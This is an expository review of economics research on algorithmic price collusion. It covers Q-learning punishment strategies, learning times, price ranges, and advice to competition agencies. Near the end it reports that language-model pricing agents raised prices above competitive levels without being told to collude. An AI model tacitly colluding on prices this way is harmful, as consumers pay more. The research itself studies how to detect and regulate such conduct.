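Den Boer and colleagues, in the two-price case, count strategies as collusive only if they are a best reply in every state. Hardly any of the fifteen-price sessions would meet that standard. Economists usually impose it because a threat is not believable if carrying it out would hurt the firm that made it. The standard matters less for an algorithm that has stopped learning, which will carry out the punishment even if doing so is unprofitable.

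The frequencies from the two-price market do not carry over to fifteen prices, and den Boer and colleagues do not claim that they do. They argue that Calvano and colleagues gave no reason to expect a different result with fifteen. One difference between the strategies is that grim trigger appeared in a few of the two-price runs but never in the 2020 experiments, where 92 percent of pairs returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 possible states.

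In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) looked for deterrence in a newer kind of algorithm that uses neural networks and can charge any price within a range. In 36 percent of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a profitable cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Such small gains are weak evidence of deterrence, because the gain from one period is always small compared with a long stream of profits, even if nobody punishes the cut.

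### Algorithms that punish price increases

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price increases set off aggressive price wars, as price cuts do. A rival has no obvious reason to retaliate against an increase, because it gains customers. Some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but question whether it works in the same way as collusion between people.

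Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 note that this is still genuine collusion, because even grim trigger punishes a firm for raising its price. But they said they were puzzled that algorithms would learn to do this by trial and error, and called for more research.

Their 2020 results suggest a possible explanation. In the forced-cut test, the rival's average response hardly varied. When both firms had been charging the same price, somewhere between 1.70 and 1.89, its next price averaged between 1.53 and 1.59 whatever the size of the cut. This is close to 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks prices at random. Each algorithm may therefore respond to any unfamiliar situation with roughly the price that worked best early on, when its rival was still exploring.

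That would explain why price increases also trigger price wars, and why both algorithms responded to a small forced cut by going below the cut price, which Calvano and colleagues considered hard to explain except as punishment. It also fits Lambin's account of the apparent punishments as leftovers from early experimentation. The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of averages and individual sessions varied a lot.

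Even if this explanation is right, price cuts could still be unprofitable, because a low-price response deters undercutting whether the algorithm learned it as a punishment or kept it from early learning. Lambin goes further and argues that these responses do not cause the high prices, which is harder to reconcile with the sessions that passed the best-reply test. Harrington's definition does not quite settle whether this is collusion, because it describes a scheme "designed" to give firms an incentive to keep prices high. A response left over from early learning is not designed for anything, although customers would pay the same high price.

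### Firms that take turns

Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2021) partly supports the 2020 result in a different kind of market. In Klein's simulations, two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices. Each responds to its rival's current price, then keeps its own price fixed while the rival responds. Klein argues that this is more realistic than having both firms change their prices at the same time. It also means that the algorithms do not need to track past prices that no longer affect profits.

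Klein found that when the algorithms had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on collusive equilibria, which they sustained by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. This deterrence emerged without the 2020 article's market or its memory of past prices.

The more prices the algorithms could choose from, the more often they fell into cycles instead. They undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. Petrol prices in some cities follow a similar pattern. Average prices were still above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one firm could usually have earned more by behaving differently. High prices of that kind do not meet Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion.

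Calvano and colleagues also object to the assumption that a firm must keep its price fixed while its rival responds. Pricing software can change prices very quickly, they point out, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that committing to a price makes coordination easier. If so, collusion between algorithms may be unusually easy in Klein's market, and even there equilibria became rarer as the number of prices grew.

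## Could real firms reach these outcomes?

Even where the threat of punishment keeps prices high, the algorithms took a long time to learn it. Calvano and colleagues reported that sessions needed between about 400,000 and several million periods to converge, with an average of 850,000 at the middle of their parameter grid. A firm would need more than 2,300 years to complete 850,000 periods if it changed its prices once a day, or about 19 months if it changed them every minute, provided a minute is long enough for customers to react and for the resulting profit to show.

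The 2020 article left open the question of how long the algorithms take to learn to collude. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the slow learning undermines the whole result, because a firm that discounts future profits would gain almost nothing from collusion that starts so late.

### Profits that come too late

Den Boer and colleagues calculate an effective horizon, the point after which all later profits make up less than 0.1 percent of the firm's discounted total. In the 2020 paper's market, a firm earns at least 0.0911 and at most 0.4270 in any period. Profits after period T therefore make up at most δ^T × 0.4270 / 0.0911 of the total, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.95, this bound falls below 0.1 percent at T = 165.

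During those 165 periods the algorithms price almost entirely at random. Even with the fastest decline in exploration that Calvano and colleagues tried, an algorithm would, on average, use its Q-values less than once to set a price in that time. What it learns later has no noticeable effect on how well it meets the objective its owner gave it.

The figure of 165 depends on taking δ = 0.95 literally. If a period is a minute, this δ implies that the firm values profit 15 minutes away at less than half of profit now, which no real business does. Den Boer and colleagues note that a firm that sets prices daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7 percent would have a δ of about 0.9999. Its horizon would be 84,516 days, or about 230 years, far short of the 2,300 years it would need for learning. But at the same interest rate, a firm that sets prices every minute would also have a horizon of about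 230 years, and it would need only 19 months for learning.

But raising δ also changes what the algorithms learn. Den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain falls as δ gets very close to 1. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent with the original prices, but the share of collusive equilibria dropped to zero in their two-price market. They suspect that the Q-values start too low to rise far enough before exploration ends. The updating formula supports this. At α = 0.15, the weight of each new profit, α(1 − δ), falls from 0.0075 to 0.000015 as δ rises from 0.95 to 0.9999, so an algorithm needs about 500 times as many updates to correct the same proportional error.

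Letting exploration fade more slowly did not stop the decline and made learning even slower. Den Boer and colleagues accept that some combination of settings might let firms profit in time. But they argue that if a firm had to tune its algorithm for that purpose, nobody could call the collusion autonomous.

### Early profits and the range of prices

Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that profits start to rise long before the algorithms converge. They compared their algorithms with hypothetical ones that charge the competitive price whenever they are not exploring, and found that the actual algorithms earned more "very soon", though only modestly more at first. "Very soon" is relative to a session of more than a million periods, and must be later than the first 165, when nearly every price is random.

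They needed that unusual comparison because random pricing is profitable in their market, where thirteen of the fifteen available prices are above the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms pricing at random would charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 each, about halfway from the competitive to the monopoly profit. When they centred the range on the competitive price instead, random pricing earned 0.164, which is 26 percent less than the competitive profit. A firm could therefore earn less than it would by competing for as long as its algorithm explored heavily.

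The critics see no obvious reason why two firms would both choose a range of prices that lies mostly above the competitive price, unless they already knew the demand or wanted high prices. Calvano and colleagues computed both the range and the starting Q-values from the demand formula, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the algorithms have no prior knowledge of their environment.

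The choice of price range has less effect on final prices. When Calvano and colleagues extended the range down to just below cost, the profit gain still exceeded 60 percent. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learners in similar markets, including some where costs were high enough that random pricing lost money. The algorithms still earned profits at least 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

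### Training before the market

A firm could avoid the cost of exploration by training its algorithm in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of such training would carry over by pairing converged algorithms with new rivals, with exploration switched off but learning left on. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, so the coordination they had learned was almost entirely specific to their original rival. The algorithms then adapted in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken to learn, reaching a slightly lower profit gain than before. Calvano and colleagues plot this recovery over 40,000 periods, which is four weeks if prices change every minute but 110 years if they change daily.

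In a stricter test, Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of algorithms separately in identical markets, then matched each algorithm with one from another pair and stopped the learning. Profits fell to roughly the competitive level and stayed there however long the new pairs played. When the algorithms could keep learning, high profits eventually returned, but the researchers doubt any firm could wait that long. In markets where the new rival's costs differed from the old one's, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average.

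They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that an algorithm learns the quirks of its training situation instead of a general rule. Two pairs of algorithms might settle on the same high price but respond quite differently to a price cut. If an algorithm from one pair is then matched with one from the other, neither responds as its new rival's strategy requires.

Eschenbaum and colleagues made the high prices last by giving each algorithm only its own previous price as input, which left it with fewer patterns to overfit. In the markets with higher costs, prices then stayed high with new rivals too. But such algorithms cannot punish a rival's price cut, so this is not collusion by Harrington's definition. A rival that looked for profitable price cuts would presumably find them.

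Den Boer and colleagues raise a more basic problem with offline training. A firm does not know how its customers respond to prices, and its algorithm can learn that only by selling to them. By contrast, a program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself because the rules are known.

### Faster algorithms

Calvano and colleagues also pointed out that Q-learning is slow by design, because it doesn't use the fact that neighbouring prices earn similar profits. The actor-critic algorithms that Frick tested in the same market learn faster. They use one neural network to estimate the long-run profit of each price and a second to choose prices based on those estimates. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the algorithms can experiment less when the best price is already clear. They maximize average profit instead of a discounted total, so they don't need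 a discount factor (δ).

These algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices change every hour. But their profit gain averaged only about 30 percent, compared with 85 percent for Q-learning. By Frick's own benchmark, two firms that priced at random would have achieved 40 percent. With four firms, punishments deterred a sizeable share of price cuts only after about 100,000 periods.

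Frick also mentions a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that passed 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. The algorithm that reached high prices fastest in Frick's simulations was therefore not colluding, and any competitor that noticed could have undercut it without being punished.

### Would a firm choose this algorithm?

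In the baseline of the 2020 article, both firms use the same algorithm with the same learning rate, exploration schedule, price range and starting Q-values, and they start it at the same time. Den Boer and colleagues argue in the published version of their article that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

That claim is somewhat overstated. Calvano and colleagues also tested algorithms with different learning and exploration rates, and in 2022 den Boer and colleagues themselves expected such differences to matter little, though they were less sure about different starting times. Firms might also end up with the same software without contacting each other, by buying it from the same supplier.

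It is even less clear why a firm would want to use Q-learning at all. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a well-known algorithm that keeps a running score for each price and chooses high-scoring prices more often. Exp3 does not use the rival's prices as an input. It is appealing because it is mathematically guaranteed not to earn much less than the best single fixed price would, whatever the rival does.

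The table shows results at δ = 0.9999. The figures are scaled like Δ but cover discounted profits from the start of learning, whereas Δ covers only profit after learning has settled.

| Firm uses | Rival uses | Original price range | Range centred on the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Exp3 | Q-learning | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Q-learning | Exp3 | 0.26 | −0.35 |
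| Exp3 | Exp3 | 0.37 | −0.05 |

With either price range, a firm earns more from Exp3 than from Q-learning, whichever algorithm its rival uses. With the original range, both firms would earn more if they kept Q-learning (0.49 each) than if they both switched to Exp3 (0.37 each), so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.95, a firm earns nearly the same from either algorithm because the horizon is too short for either to learn much.

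This is good evidence that a firm would not want to train a Q-learner in a live market, but it does not show that Exp3 can break up existing collusion. Two Q-learners earn 0.49, almost exactly what random pricing earns, and they still choose 71 percent of their prices at random at the end of the 84,516-period horizon, so Exp3 is profiting from a rival that is still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues had left open whether a competitor could exploit their algorithms during learning. They claimed only that there was little to exploit afterwards, and that claim relies on the best-reply calculation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results cast doubt on.

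Other simulations also suggest that Q-learning is a poor choice for firms. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) finds that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit Q-learners that seem to collude, and argues that better software may therefore make markets more competitive. In *Strategic choice of price-setting algorithms* (Buchali, Grüb and colleagues, 2023), firms choose between pricing rules. Two firms using Q-learning are not in equilibrium, because a firm could earn more with a simpler rule.

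Many firms will continue to leave pricing to people. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner put trained algorithms into laboratory markets with human sellers. In markets with two firms, prices tended to rise as algorithms replaced people. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition only if most of the firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. Collusive behaviour learned in a simulation can thus persist against some unfamiliar rivals, at least in a simple market.

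### Coordination without communication

Some economists doubted the danger before the 2020 article appeared. Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, and Kühn and Tadelis (2018), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Pricing*, responded to earlier warnings, many from legal scholars. Ezrachi and Stucke's book *Virtual Competition* (2016) was among the best known. Schwalbe argued that these scholars made algorithmic collusion look far too easy, since people in laboratory markets with more than two firms rarely collude unless they can communicate. Kühn and Tadelis argued that algorithms do not remove the difficulty of coordinating on a price. When firms compete repeatedly, many collusive outcomes are possible, and the firms have to settle on the same one.

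In the 2020 simulations, three or four algorithms raised prices well above the competitive level without communicating, which partly answers this question. But the experiments that paired algorithms with new rivals support the sceptics. The algorithms had learned to coordinate by playing against one fixed rival for a very long time, and most of what they had learned was useless against any other.

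### Evidence from petrol stations and language models

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone.

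This pattern and the gradual rise in margins, over about two years, are what one would expect if the programs had to learn to collude with each other. But two years is too short for the 2020 algorithms. Prices changed about once an hour, so two years is some 17,500 periods, while a million periods would take 114 years. Frick notes that people have taken about as long to learn to collude in another petrol market. The stations' managers may have played a part, or the software may have followed fixed rules that react quickly to nearby prices. The study is therefore evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but not of how it does so.

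Language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, avoid the slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, without instructions to collude. They kept prices high partly to avoid price wars, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

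The objection about time has little force here, because the models are already trained and do not need to try hundreds of thousands of random prices. The objection that firms would have to choose the same algorithm is also weaker, since a few companies supply the leading models. It is less clear whether the agents would punish a price cut or only expect others to punish it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines what such agents learn when they are trained in markets with reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning.

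### Advice to competition agencies

Den Boer and colleagues conclude in the 2026 article that agencies do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms in general. They advise agencies to watch for firms that use software to carry out a cartel agreement, or that write it in order to collude. Eschenbaum and colleagues likewise think the danger may lie in what firms do beforehand, such as coordinating the design of their algorithms.

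Den Boer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that programmers could certainly build algorithms that learn to collude and also perform well, and they set out what a convincing demonstration would need. Demand should vary randomly, and the firms should not know how it depends on prices. The firms should not have to start at the same time. Researchers should measure profit over the whole period that matters to the firm, and the algorithm should also do well against competitive rivals. To meet the last condition, an algorithm would probably need one part that colludes, one that competes and one that chooses which of the two to use. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that agencies learn to recognize this structure in a program's code.

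Calvano and colleagues proposed that agencies and courts that suspect collusion should subpoena the algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Nobody can test human managers this way, so agencies have to infer their intentions from documents and prices. Calvano and colleagues think such tests would reduce the risk that stricter enforcement punishes innocent firms.

The two proposals are compatible, and the criticisms suggest how an agency should run the tests. The agency would need the trained programs of all the competing firms, because an algorithm that colludes with its usual rival may compete when paired with a different one. Forcing one price cut and watching the response would not be enough, since den Boer and colleagues' counterexample would pass that test.
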